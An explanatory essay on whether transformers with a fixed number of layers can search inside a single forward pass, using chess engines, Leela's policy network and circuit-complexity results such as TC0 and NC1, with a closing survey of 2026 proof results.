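# Can a Fixed-Depth Transformer Search? Chess, Layers and Step-by-Step Reasoning

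## How chess programs search and how a transformer makes a prediction

Nearly all strong chess programs, called engines, choose their moves by search. They generate possible continuations from the current position, evaluate the positions these lead to, and compare the results. On the fastest hardware, Stockfish 18, the January 2026 version of the leading engine, can search more than 500 million positions per second. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, instead makes a prediction by passing its input through a fixed number of layers, about fifteen in a typical chess network. The number of layers stays the same however hard the position is.

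Even so, transformers trained on chess play well without an engine, and people disagree about what happens inside them. Looking first at search as programmers write it helps define what would count as search inside a network.

### Searching a small tree

Shannon (1950) described the basic method in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*. The game forms a tree with the present position as its root. Every legal move leads to a new position, and the opponent's replies branch off from there. One move by one player is a ply. In principle, a machine could follow every branch to the end of the game and work backwards to find the best first move. But with about 30 legal moves in a typical position and games of 40 moves a side, there are some 10¹²⁰ variations. Shannon estimated that a machine handling one every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

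So the program stops after a few plies and applies an evaluation function, which scores the position. Shannon's rough example counts a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, subtracts half a point for each weak pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each available move. Modern Stockfish still searches, but uses a small neural network to score positions.

Shannon drew a tree of two plies, with three moves for White and three replies to each. The right-hand column below has Shannon's values, and the nine scores are made up to fit them. High scores favour White.

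| White's move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Value after Black's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5 | +1 | +3 | +1 |
| B | −7 | +8 | +2 | −7 |
| C | +4 | −6 | +9 | −6 |

Minimax is the rule that each side picks what is best for itself. Black takes the lowest score in each row, and White then takes the row whose lowest score is highest, which is A, worth +1. The +9 under C is the highest score in the table, but Black has no reason to allow it. With more plies, the program keeps alternating between lowest and highest scores, working from the last ply back to the root.

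Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same move with less work. The program evaluates all of row A and finds that A is worth +1. In row B the first reply already scores −7, so B cannot beat A whatever the other two scores are, and the program skips them. In row C the first reply scores +4, so C could still beat A, but the second scores −6, which rules C out, and the program skips the +9. It has evaluated six of the nine positions. The saving depends heavily on the order. The program would have evaluated all nine positions if it had started with B, then C, then A, but only five if it had taken the best move and the best replies first.

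The saving grows quickly with the number of plies. If every position has *w* moves and the number of plies *d* is even, the full tree has *w*^*d* end positions, and the smallest tree alpha-beta can search has 2*w*^(*d*/2) − 1. *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?* (Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1994) gives the average number of moves in chess as 35. At six plies, alpha-beta would then examine 85,749 end positions at best, instead of about 1.8 billion. Engines therefore put much effort into guessing which move to try first. In the chess program that Plaat and colleagues measured, when some move could cut a branch short, the first move tried did so roughly 90% of the time or more.

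Search also compensates for a weakness of the evaluation function. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, a count of the pieces misleadingly puts White a queen ahead. Shannon's solution was to play out exchanges move by move and score a position only once it was quiet.

### Search with a neural network inside it

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that searches differently. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a policy, which is a list of probabilities over moves, and a value, which is an estimate of the game's result. A network that outputs a policy is called a policy network and one that outputs a value is called a value network, so AlphaZero's network is both.

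The search around it is Monte Carlo tree search, which runs many simulations. Each simulation starts at the root and moves down the tree. At each step it favors moves with few visits so far, a high probability from the policy, and a high average value over the earlier simulations that chose them.

In the small tree, the nine scores can serve as the network's values, with each simulation playing one move and one reply. If the policy favours C, the search starts there and reaches +4. It then tries another reply to C and reaches −6, which lowers C's average to −1. The next three simulations try A and reach +5, +1 and +3, an average of 3. One simulation tries the untried move B and reaches −7. The search picks Black's replies by the same rule, applied from Black's side, so further simulations through A mostly go to the reply worth +1. After three more simulations reach that reply, A's average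 is 2. A now has six visits, C two and B one. The program plays the most visited move, A.

The average of 2 differs from the minimax value of +1, but moves towards it as more visits go to Black's best reply. Silver and colleagues saw an advantage in averaging, because a neural network's occasional odd errors tend to cancel in an average, whereas minimax carries the largest error up to the root. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second against 70 million for the Stockfish of the day, and lost none of their 100 games. Good guesses about where to look can evidently make up for examining far fewer positions. Human players are even more selective. Shannon cites an experiment in which a chess master, thinking aloud, considered 44 positions before deciding on a move.

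AlphaZero plays against itself using search, and training then adjusts its network so that the policy matches the search's visit counts and the value matches the final result. The network thus learns to predict immediately what the search took longer to find. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) explains that the games played with search are slightly better than those the network has learned from so far, so each round supplies better training material for the next.

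Developers measure the resulting strength in Elo points. If one player's rating is *D* points above another's, the first player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)), counting a draw as half a point. A 100-point lead gives an expected score of about 64%, and a 400-point lead about 91%. On the usual scales, weak players are rated around 500 and the strongest humans around 3000. Rating differences are meaningful only within one pool of players. For example, one network in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) was rated 2895 against humans on the website Lichess and 2299 against other programs there.

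### What happens in a forward pass

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token's position, the network keeps a vector, a list of numbers that it revises layer by layer. The original transformer, described in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), used vectors of 512 numbers and stacks of six layers.

A layer has two parts. The part called attention lets positions exchange information. From the vector at each position the network computes a query, a key and a "value" (which has nothing to do with the value of a chess position). It multiplies the query at one position with the keys at the others, turns the products into weights that add up to one, and brings in the sum of the values under those weights:

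output at *t* = Σₛ *a*(*t*,*s*) · *v*(*s*), where *a*(*t*,*s*) is proportional to exp(*q*(*t*) · *k*(*s*)).

Each position therefore takes the most information from the positions whose keys best match its query. The other part, the feed-forward block, then processes each position separately. *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* (2025) points out that information moves between positions only through attention. In a language model, each position can draw on itself and earlier positions but not on later ones.

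After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The surrounding program picks a token, adds it to the end of the row, and runs the model again to predict the next one.

Within a forward pass, information only moves up through the layers, so a result that first appears in layer 12 cannot return to layer 3 for further processing. Once the model has written the result as a token, however, the next pass takes it in at the first layer, and all the layers can process it. Text that a model writes before its answer, and can use in this way, is called a chain of thought. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 write long ones before they answer.

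### Board networks and language models

Much of the evidence comes from networks that are not trained on ordinary text. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine modelled on AlphaZero. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied its policy network without the tree search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each of the board's 64 squares is one position in the transformer's input, and every square can attend to every other. One forward pass gives a probability for every legal move. None of the network's output is fed back in as input, and after the opponent's reply it starts afresh from the new board.

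A language model, by contrast, is trained on chess as one subject among many. It typically receives a game as a list of moves and has to infer where the pieces stand. It has learned to continue text, including records of badly played games. It can, however, write out intermediate steps. Findings about board networks show what a transformer can learn from large numbers of chess positions, but they don't necessarily apply to language models. Nor does a language model's failure at chess show that the transformer architecture is at fault.

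Chess programs described as playing "without search" can still do a very shallow search. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of playing from a network alone. The program can play the policy's top-ranked move, which takes one forward pass. Or it can try every legal move, get the network's value for each, and play the best, which takes about 20 passes by the paper's conservative count. Strictly speaking, the second method is a one-ply search run by the program outside the network, though good play still depends mostly on the network's judgement. The models that Ruoss and colleagues rated also score each legal move separately.

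### Search, look-ahead and amortised evaluation

A network can judge a position well in one pass if it has learned from the results of earlier searches. Ruoss and colleagues trained such a network on positions from 10 million human games. They had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in each position, which produced 15.3 billion scores and would have taken a single processor about 8,864 days. The network learned to predict these scores, so it can judge a position directly from the patterns it learned. This is amortised evaluation, in which the computation another program spent on searching beforehand is spread over the network's later judgements.

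That describes how the network learned to make its judgements, but not how it computes them. Ruoss and colleagues raise the possibility that a transformer might unroll the repeated steps of a search across its layers.

In one of the puzzles used by Jenner and colleagues, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn is forced to take it, and a rook then gives checkmate on h4. A network might choose the knight move because such a sacrifice usually works in positions that look like this one, which would be amortised evaluation. It might instead carry information about the rook's later arrival on h4 and use it to choose the move. That would be look-ahead, meaning the use of information about future states, and it requires only a single line of play. To search, the network would have to generate several continuations, evaluate them and compare the results, as the programs above did with A, B and C. All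 three methods would produce the same move, so a correct answer alone cannot show which one the network used. The methods can also be combined, as in Stockfish, which searches and uses a learned evaluation at the end of every line.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines search more strictly, requiring that both the choice of the next step and the decision to stop depend on what has been found so far. Alpha-beta pruning meets this definition because a −7 in the right place ends the work on a branch. Plain minimax over two plies does not, because it evaluates nine positions whatever their values. A fixed stack of layers is at a disadvantage under this definition because it cannot add steps when a problem turns out to be hard. The looser definition, which requires only comparing continuations, allows for a small, bounded search within one pass, though only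 evidence can show whether that happens.

### Three questions

A network with a fixed number of layers can express search if some setting of its parameters would make it search, whether or not anyone ever finds that setting. Theorems bear on whether such a setting exists, and on what changes when the network can write intermediate steps or run its layers repeatedly.

To find out whether training produces such a setting, researchers train networks on problems that require search, then test them on larger problems or on ones where shortcuts fail.

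Playing strength and tests of immediate answers are only indirect evidence of whether a trained network searches when it picks a move or an answer, because amortised evaluation can also produce good moves. Studies of network internals provide more direct evidence. Jenner and colleagues report look-ahead in Leela's network, and Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports signs that it considers several lines of play. Even so, look-ahead may not determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines whether look-ahead can run normally in Leela and still be overridden by learned preferences. Reasoning models write out part of their process, and researchers can also compare their results with and without the written steps.

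If a trained network does search, then it can express search and training found a way to do it, at least for problems of that size. But a proof that suitable parameters exist does not guarantee that training will find them.

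## The argument from a fixed number of layers

Because a transformer's layers are fixed in number, several writers have concluded that it cannot search within a single prediction.

Cole Wyeth, a PhD student in computer science at the University of Waterloo, wrote in the forum essay *My model of what is going on with LLMs* that "only a fixed number of compute cycles can be spent on each prediction". GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, has 96 layers. Lunt (2025) concluded in *My AI Predictions for 2027* that in one prediction it cannot solve a problem that takes more than 96 steps, unless it has memorised the answer. One of Lunt's examples is the Collatz sequence that starts at 27, which takes 111 steps to reach 1. Each step halves the number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd. *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning* (2025) puts the general limit at roughly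 *L* steps for *L* layers, and counts combinatorial search among the tasks this limit affects.

The argument has two premises:

1. Within a forward pass, each layer can build only on the results of the layers below it. The number of layers therefore limits how many computations can depend on one another in a row.
2. A search is a series of computations that depend on one another, and the number it needs varies with the position.

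It follows that, for any network, some positions could need a longer search than one pass can carry out. Theorems about constant-depth circuits support the first premise for problems that grow without limit. But a network might still search the positions that need few steps, so the conclusion is weaker than the claim that transformers cannot search. The stronger claim also requires that real chess positions need more steps than the network can carry out in one pass, and that no shorter computation finds the same move. Most of the disagreement is about these two assumptions.

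Nwadike and colleagues use a strict definition of search that includes the second premise. They accept that a transformer can apply a fixed series of operations one after another, but argue that it struggles to choose the operations along the way, because a forward pass has no sequential steps. They also argue that it has no mechanism for stopping at the right moment.

This argument goes too far for short searches. Layers run in sequence, and what a layer does to a vector depends on what earlier layers have written to it. A layer with several operations in its weights could therefore apply whichever one fits. If the search finishes early, the remaining layers can pass the answer on unchanged. The difficulty arises when a search needs more steps than the layers can provide.

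Lunt adds that a network cannot backtrack, because information never returns to an earlier layer. A program that follows one line at a time must backtrack when that line fails, but a network could carry several lines through its layers in parallel and drop the ones that fail. It is less clear how many layers this would take. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) represents a search as nested brackets, with deeper parts of the tree corresponding to deeper nesting. The paper assumes, but does not prove, that deeper nesting needs more layers.

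### Computation at earlier token positions

One reader of Wyeth's essay objected that a language model does not start from nothing at each token. Attention keeps the vectors from earlier positions available, and training adjusts the network to make good use of them. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* explains that the training signal flows back through attention and reinforces earlier computation that helps later predictions. A model reading the record of a chess game could therefore work out a threat at move 20 and use the result at move 21.

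This also corrects Lunt's comparison of a language model to a person who may think for ten seconds, writes down one word, and then forgets everything about the problem except the words written so far. A participant in the discussion of *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* points out that if a model reaches a decision in an early layer at one position, later layers at all the following positions can use that decision, even if no token records it.

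Wyeth at first conceded the point and expected models to consider a sequence in more depth as it grew longer. Another commenter then pointed out that information can move to a later position only by also moving up a layer. What the network computes at position A in layer 1 can reach position B in layer 2 and position C in layer 3. On a 1,000-token prompt, GPT-3 performs 96,000 layer computations (96 layers at each of 1,000 positions), but no chain of dependent computations includes more than 96 of them. Wyeth accepted this too and concluded that a model can keep most of its earlier thinking but gets no extra layers in which to build on it.

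Earlier token positions therefore let the model do more work in parallel. In chess, any computation that depends on the opponent's latest move has to begin at the tokens that record that move. The model could have prepared answers to several likely moves beforehand, much as engines use the opponent's thinking time, but it would have had to prepare them all in parallel and then pick one. A board network such as Leela's can't do even this, because it starts afresh after every move.

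### The size of the tree and the size of the network

With 35 legal moves in every position, the tree grows as follows.

| Plies | End positions in the full tree | End positions for alpha-beta at its best |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 |
| 4 | 1,500,625 | 2,449 |
| 6 | 1,838,265,625 | 85,749 |

BT4, one of Leela's strongest networks, has 15 layers and 64 positions, with a vector of 1,024 numbers at each position, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). It therefore holds 65,536 numbers after each layer, while the full four-ply tree has about 23 times as many end positions. Over the whole pass, the layers produce 960 vectors (15 times 64), so a network that gave each end position its own vector would run out of vectors before finishing two plies.

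At its best, alpha-beta reduces four plies to 2,449 end positions, which leaves about 27 numbers for each, enough for a score and a few notes about the board. But this best case assumes that the program already tries the right move first everywhere, so the search only confirms what the program has already guessed. Fixing White's best moves and trying every reply by Black gives 1,225 of the end positions and shows that Black cannot do better. Fixing Black's best replies and trying every move by White gives another 1,225. The two sets share one line, in which both sides play their best.

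These numbers rule out a full four-ply search that keeps every end position separate, but not a more compact method. The boards in a tree differ by only a few moved pieces, and a single fact, such as that moving a certain knight loses the queen behind it, can settle thousands of lines at once. A network could store that fact without representing the lines themselves.

### What has to happen in sequence

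In Shannon's tree of three moves with three replies each, a machine with enough processors can evaluate all nine end positions at once, then compare the replies, and then compare the moves, so the whole search takes three stages. Alpha-beta evaluates fewer positions, but it has to finish searching move A before it can dismiss B and C. In the Monte Carlo search, each simulation needs the averages from earlier ones. These methods save work on large trees by using early results to choose where to look next, but this makes the chain of dependent steps longer.

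Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, illustrate the difference with Sudoku. Many easy puzzles and one hard puzzle may require the same total computation. Extra processors help with the easy puzzles, where a solver can fill many blanks independently, but mostly sit idle on the hard one, where each blank depends on others. The *Neural Affinity* paper cites an estimate of 20 to 60 reasoning steps for a typical Sudoku. If each step takes one layer, that is more layers than BT4 has.

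The number of layers in a transformer limits how many dependent steps it can compute in sequence. Its width, meaning the number of sequence positions and the size of the vector at each, limits how much it can compute in parallel. Evaluating many end positions at once requires width, while playing out a line move by move and using its result to choose the next line requires layers.

Width can replace layers, but the network must be much wider. Liu and colleagues note that a machine can guess whole sequences and check all the steps of each guess in parallel, instead of working out a sequence step by step. The number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. In chess, a queen or a knight on an empty board can move between 1,792 pairs of starting and finishing squares, which cover nearly every kind of move. Guessing four plies at once, without first finding out which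 moves are legal, means checking 1,792⁴ lines, or about 10 trillion, which is almost seven million times the number of legal lines.

Liu and colleagues also point to an experiment in which networks learned to control a simulated humanoid body. A network with 8 layers of width 256 did better than one with 4 layers of width 4,096. This is evidence that extra width does not always make up for having fewer layers, though controlling a body is a very different task from searching a game tree.

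*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) shows that a network does not necessarily need one layer for every ply it looks ahead. The network in the paper has to find a path through a graph, a set of nodes joined by one-way links. Suppose that each node already has a record of everything within four steps of it. In the next layer, it can collect the records of all the nodes in its own record, which then covers everything within eight steps. Each further layer doubles the distance. With *k* layers, where *k* is at least 3, the paper's construction looks 1 + 2^(*k*−3) steps ahead, so fifteen layers would give 4,097 steps.

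The network in this construction receives every link in the graph as input, and its vectors grow with the number of nodes. A chess network receives only the current board, so it would have to generate and store the tree itself, which already has more than a million nodes at four plies. Chess also has an opponent, so finding a path to checkmate is not enough if Black can leave it. The doubling trick thus needs fewer layers but more width, and it works best on narrow trees or where many lines lead to the same few facts.

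### Copies of the evaluator

A search program stores its evaluation function once and calls it as often as needed. Fabien Roger argued that a transformer cannot reuse a function this way within one token position, a point Alex Mallen reported alongside a small experiment with language models. Each layer applies its weights once per token position, to a single vector. If that vector contains information on 35 candidate moves, the network cannot run them one by one through the same evaluation circuit (the weights that do the evaluation). To score them in parallel, it needs 35 copies of the circuit, and training has to produce every copy.

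The same weights do run many times across positions. If the text lists the candidates, a language model can evaluate each one at the position where it appears. If the model has to generate the candidates itself, or the text specifies what to compare only after listing them, the model would need a way to assign them to positions that hold unrelated words. Mallen took this as a reason to expect training to favour other methods over search within a single position.

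A board network is better placed because it has 64 squares and could give each of 35 moves its own. At two plies, though, there are 1,225 end positions, or about 19 per square, so the network would need about 20 copies of its evaluator. The Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied has 109 million parameters, so each copy could have at most 5.5 million, and that would leave none for generating the moves or comparing the scores. A network that searches internally must therefore use a much weaker evaluator than it could have if it used all its parameters to judge one position. Copies can share some of their work, because whether Black's king is exposed matters to many lines, but the more they share, the less the process resembles separate evaluations.

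The same problem arises from one layer to the next. Each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own weights, so a model that learns a routine in layer 5 for extending a line by one ply must learn it again in layer 9 to use it there. A looped transformer avoids this by applying the same layers repeatedly.

### A table of every position

Ordinary chess has a finite number of positions, so in principle a table could list the best move in each, and a player could look up each move without searching. Shannon considered such a dictionary in 1950 but dismissed it as impractical because he estimated that there were roughly 10⁴³ positions.

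The objection is logically sound, because a theorem about problems that grow without limit cannot show that a network must fail on a board of 64 squares. The argument from layers has to be about networks of a practical size, which cannot hold a literal table of positions. At one parameter per entry, the 109 million parameters of Leela's network would cover about one position in 10³⁵. Liu and colleagues make the same point about shallow networks in general, which they say need exponentially many weights to solve an inherently serial problem, and exponentially large datasets to train those weights.

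But Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that their claims concern the general problem, including its hardest cases. A parallel method may handle most cases that arise in practice, or give answers that are close enough. This matters for chess because a player needs good moves in the positions that games actually reach. A network can store patterns that each cover a huge number of positions, even if it gets the exceptions wrong.

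The lookup-table discussion applies a similar idea to language models, describing them as vast collections of short computations, with the input selecting a few. One participant suspects that general-purpose search needs long serial computation on a model of the world. Another replies that shallow circuits can, in the limit, produce almost any behaviour because they can be combined into arbitrary programs. Both could be right, since combining circuits into a long program takes either many layers or many passes.

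### Searching fewer positions

Many of the 1.5 million lines in the four-ply tree are ones that no competent player would consider. If a network's early layers could narrow the choice to three moves at every ply, 81 lines would remain. With two moves at every ply, even six plies would give only 64 lines, few enough that width would no longer be a serious obstacle.

The number of layers still limits how deep the search can go. Suppose that generating each ply takes two layers and comparing the results at each ply takes one more. Four plies then use 12 of BT4's 15 layers and leave three for evaluation, while six plies would need 18 before any evaluation. These costs per ply are only guesses, and a network that used something like Ma and Sojoudi's doubling might need fewer layers. If these guesses are roughly right, a short tactical search could fit into one pass, provided that the network chooses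 well which moves to include.

A network has limited ability to recover from a bad guess about which moves to examine. When an engine finds that its preferred line is refuted, it can go back and examine a move it had passed over. A network can do this only if it has layers left, or if it was already processing that move alongside the others.

A better evaluation also reduces the number of plies worth searching. With a perfect one, scoring the position after each legal move would be enough. The network would then be playing by amortised evaluation, and the argument from layers would be true but would not affect its moves. Real evaluations are imperfect. Liu and colleagues reproduce results for the board game Hex in which more Monte Carlo search improved play at every level of training, and only programs that searched during the game reached perfect play. Those results don't isolate the effect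 of a longer chain of steps, because each additional simulation also adds an evaluation.

Humans can play good chess with little search. One forum commenter argued that a "backtracking transformer" would need room in its input for every board it examined, and noted that Stockfish examines millions. Another replied that people backtrack while examining far fewer. At 64 tokens a board, the end positions of the four-ply tree would take up 96 million tokens, while the 44 positions that Shannon's chess master considered would take up 2,816.

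The reply answers the argument from sheer numbers but is weaker against the argument from layers, because the master went through those 44 positions while thinking aloud and could let each one influence where to look next. A participant in the lookup-table discussion compares a forward pass to a person thinking for perhaps a second, assuming 100 layers and 5 milliseconds per neuron firing. Those figures actually give half a second, and BT4's 15 layers would come to 75 milliseconds. The comparison is loose, since a layer does much more than one round of neuron firing. Still, the closest human equivalent of a single pass is a move played at a glance. A player who stops to calculate is more like a model that writes out its reasoning, which gets another pass through all its layers with every token.

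## What is proved about networks of fixed depth

Counting the layers and end positions of one network gives only a limited answer, because it depends on guesses about how the network would use them. Complexity theory avoids these guesses by studying how much computation a task needs as the length of its input, *n*, increases, and whether a network with a fixed number of layers can solve the task at every length. Some of the answers are proved outright, while others depend on unproved conjectures. Several conjectures in the same field were disproved in autumn 2026.

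### Circuits and complexity classes

A circuit is a set of logic gates wired together without loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the longest chain of gates between input and output. Each circuit takes inputs of only one length, so solving a problem for inputs of every length requires a circuit family, with one circuit for each length *n*. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains that circuits suit transformers better than older models of computation do because a transformer, like a shallow circuit, works in a fixed number of stages and does a great deal in parallel within each stage.

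The weakest class here is AC0. Its circuits have constant depth and polynomial size, so the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. The gates compute AND, OR and NOT, and the AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs. Such circuits can detect whether a rook attacks the king on a board of any size. For every square where a rook could stand in line with the king, an AND gate checks that the rook is there and that the squares between are empty, and one OR gate combines the results. But no family of AC0 circuits can compute parity, which is whether the number of ones in the input is odd. This was proved in the 1980s, and Meiburg (2026) has since written a proof verified by the proof checker Lean.

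TC0 adds majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. If some of those inputs are constants, the gate can test whether at least *k* of the others are 1, for any *k*. These tests are enough to compute parity. With five inputs, the number of 1s is odd if it is at least 1 but not at least 2, at least 3 but not at least 4, or at least 5. The circuit runs all the tests at once, so its depth stays the same as the number of inputs grows.

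| Class | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Constant depth; AND, OR and NOT gates | Does a rook attack the king? |
| TC0 | The same with majority gates | Which side has more pieces? |
| NC1 | Two-input gates; depth grows like log *n* | Which of five cups hides the ball after a list of swaps? |
| L | Programs whose working memory grows like log *n* | Where does a chain of links end, if each node has only one link out? |
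| NL | The same, but the program may guess its next step | Is there a path from one node of a graph to another? |
| P | Programs whose running time is polynomial | Who wins a two-player game on a given graph? |

With log *n* bits of memory, a program can store a few node numbers, but not a list of the nodes it has visited. A program in NL solves a problem if some series of guesses leads it to the right node and no series leads it to a wrong "yes".

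Each class in the table contains the ones above it if the circuit families are uniform, meaning that a single simple program can write out the circuit for any *n*. TC0 is strictly larger than AC0 because it contains parity and AC0 does not. No one knows whether any class below TC0 in the table is strictly larger than TC0, and much of the argument about transformers depends on this question. Each example in the last four rows is complete for its class, meaning that every other problem in the class can be translated into it by very simple steps. A TC0 family that solved the cup problem would therefore solve everything in NC1.

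### Why a transformer fits inside TC0

In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) start from a limit they proved two years earlier. A transformer with a constant number of layers that stores each number in about log *n* bits can solve only problems in TC0. The proof replaces every operation in the network with a small circuit.

Most operations involve only a few numbers at a time. The network looks up the vector for a token and its position, multiplies a query by a key, takes the exponential of the result, or applies the feed-forward block to one vector. If the numbers total *c* log *n* bits, they can take only *n*^*c* different combinations of values. A circuit can therefore compute any such operation with a complete table, using an AND gate to recognise each possible input and OR gates to produce the answer. The table has polynomial size and constant depth.

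Attention needs more than a table, because one position may depend on all *n* others. The circuit has to add *n* numbers to get the total of the weights, and again for each entry of the weighted sum. Majority gates can do this in constant depth, but AND and OR gates cannot, because finding the last digit of a binary sum means computing the parity of the last digits of the numbers added. Dividing by the total involves only a few numbers, so another table can do it. If the vectors grow with *n*, majority gates can also compute the longer sums.

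All positions go through these steps in parallel, which makes the circuit larger but no deeper. If one layer needs depth *c*, then *k* layers need depth *ck*. Since *c* and *k* are both constants, the whole network fits inside TC0.

The limit on precision matters because, with unlimited digits, a single number could encode the entire input and one multiplication could process all of it, so the tables would no longer have polynomial size. The assumption of log *n* bits is generous by practical standards. It lets the network write down any position's number, or a weight of 1/*n*, whereas real networks typically use at most 32 bits per number however long the input is.

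According to *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026), transformers in which each position attends only to its single best match stay inside AC0, while those that average over several positions reach up to TC0. This fits the proof above, because a network that doesn't average never has to add *n* numbers.

If one set of weights serves inputs of every length, a simple program can write out the corresponding circuits, and the circuit family is called uniform. If the weights can differ for each length, the network is still in TC0, but only in the non-uniform version, where the circuits can contain information that no program could compute.

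TC0 is an upper bound on what transformers of this kind can compute, so none of them can solve a task outside it. A particular network may also have too few layers or too little width to solve a task inside it.

### Where search falls

Search to a fixed number of plies is inside TC0. Suppose that every line either ends in a win for White or doesn't. Minimax then needs only an OR gate where White moves, since one winning move is enough, and an AND gate where Black moves, since every reply has to lose. A tree of *d* plies becomes a circuit of *d* levels. On an *n*-by-*n* board, a move takes a piece from one of *n*² squares to another, so there are roughly *n*⁴ conceivable moves and *n*^(4*d*) lines of *d* plies. For any fixed *d*, the number of lines is polynomial in *n*, and a circuit can play out and check them all in parallel. Looking for mate in two needs only AC0. Counting the pieces at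 the end of each line requires majority gates, but the search stays inside TC0.

So no theorem about TC0 can show that a transformer can't look, for example, six plies ahead. The obstacle at six plies is again width, because *n*^24 is so large.

When the number of plies can grow, the difficulty depends on how the game is presented to the network. If the input is the whole tree, written with nested brackets and the result of every line, finding the winner is the same as evaluating a formula of ANDs and ORs, which is complete for NC1. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve this problem for trees of every height only if TC0 equals NC1.

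Chess players often reach one position by several move orders, and a tree lists it separately each time. A graph lists each position once and can be exponentially smaller. If only one player moves, finding a route to a winning node is graph reachability, which is complete for NL and therefore outside TC0 if TC0 differs from NL. With an opponent who also moves, deciding who wins is complete for P and therefore outside TC0 if TC0 differs from P. Since NC1 is contained in NL and NL in P, a proof that TC0 differs from NC1 would place the tree problem and both graph problems outside TC0. For the two-player graph, the weaker assumption that TC0 differs from P is enough.

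These results concern games written out in full in the input, so every position counts towards *n*. A chess network receives only the board, and the same search is far harder when measured against an input that small.

### The conjectures in December 2026

Nobody had separated TC0 from NC1 by August 2026, according to *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online catalogue of open problems. The entry reports that Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks proved in 1997 that a threshold circuit of depth *d* (one built from gates like those of TC0) needs at least about *n*^(1 + 1/2.41^*d*) wires to compute parity. The exponent falls from 1.07 at depth 3 to 1.00015 at depth 10. If someone showed that evaluating formulas requires *n*^(1+ε) wires at every constant depth, with the same ε > 0 throughout, that would prove TC0 differs from NC1.

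The gap looks tiny, but it is hard to close for a known reason. TC0 circuits can apparently compute functions that no efficient test can tell apart from random ones. The standard way of proving that circuits are too weak for a task would provide such a test, so a proof for TC0 probably has to work differently.

On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of AI proofs, two of which Aaronson (2026) singles out in *Podcast about the Topic*. One proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns approximate solutions to optimisation problems. The other proves that L equals BPL, which means that random choices do not let programs with logarithmic memory solve any more problems. This is a substantial result about L, but it does not determine whether TC0 is smaller than L. Aaronson also lists what was missing from the release, including a proof that P differs from NP.

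In November, a Claude model proved that VP differs from VNP, settling an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP. The proof leaves P versus NP itself unresolved, as NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* points out, and Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* still described that problem as open on 3 December.

Outside researchers noticed a proof about circuit size in an OpenAI paper of 24 November on matrix multiplication. It shows that general Boolean circuits need at least *n*(log *n*)^*a* gates, for some positive *a*, to decide whether all the items in a list are different. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that earlier bounds of this kind grew only in proportion to *n*. The new bound still grows more slowly than *n*^(1+ε) for every positive ε. It also concerns a problem for which no bound could separate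 TC0 from NC1, because a constant-depth circuit can compare all pairs of items at once, which puts the problem inside AC0.

None of these results separates TC0 from NC1, L, NL or P. So the claim that fixed-depth transformers cannot solve graph reachability, or evaluate written-out game trees of every height, still depends on a conjecture.

*A More Impressive Use of AI then Proving the Unique Game Conjecture* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) recounts how three widely trusted assumptions about the difficulty of problems failed that October, which is some reason to be careful with conjectures. One was the exponential time hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes time 2^(*cn*) for some positive *c*, where *n* is the number of variables. OpenAI's algorithm takes only 2^(O(*n* log log *n*/√log *n*)). Any limit on transformers derived from that hypothesis needs a new justification.

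Still, these assumptions failed by small margins. Under one of them, the best possible exponent was 2, and the new algorithm achieves 1.9992. The improvement for 3-SAT is larger but leaves the running time close to exponential. If TC0 equalled P, every efficient program would have an equivalent that finishes in a constant number of parallel steps. That would be far more surprising, so TC0 ≠ P remains a much safer assumption than the ones that failed.

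### Chess on an *n*-by-*n* board

For chess itself, some limits can be proved without any conjecture. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that generalised chess is EXPTIME-complete. The board has *n* by *n* squares, each side has one king and a number of other pieces that grows with *n*, and the question is whether White can force a win from a given position. EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in exponential time, and its complete problems are the hardest in the class. Programs can provably solve more problems in exponential time than in polynomial time, so no polynomial-time program can solve generalised chess. Since uniform TC0 lies inside P, no uniform transformer of constant depth can solve it either.

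This result is firm, but it isn't specific to transformers. It applies to any engine whose thinking time is polynomial in the size of the board, however it searches. Anyone who cites it to show that neural networks need help from a search program must accept that the search program would also fail unless it had exponential time.

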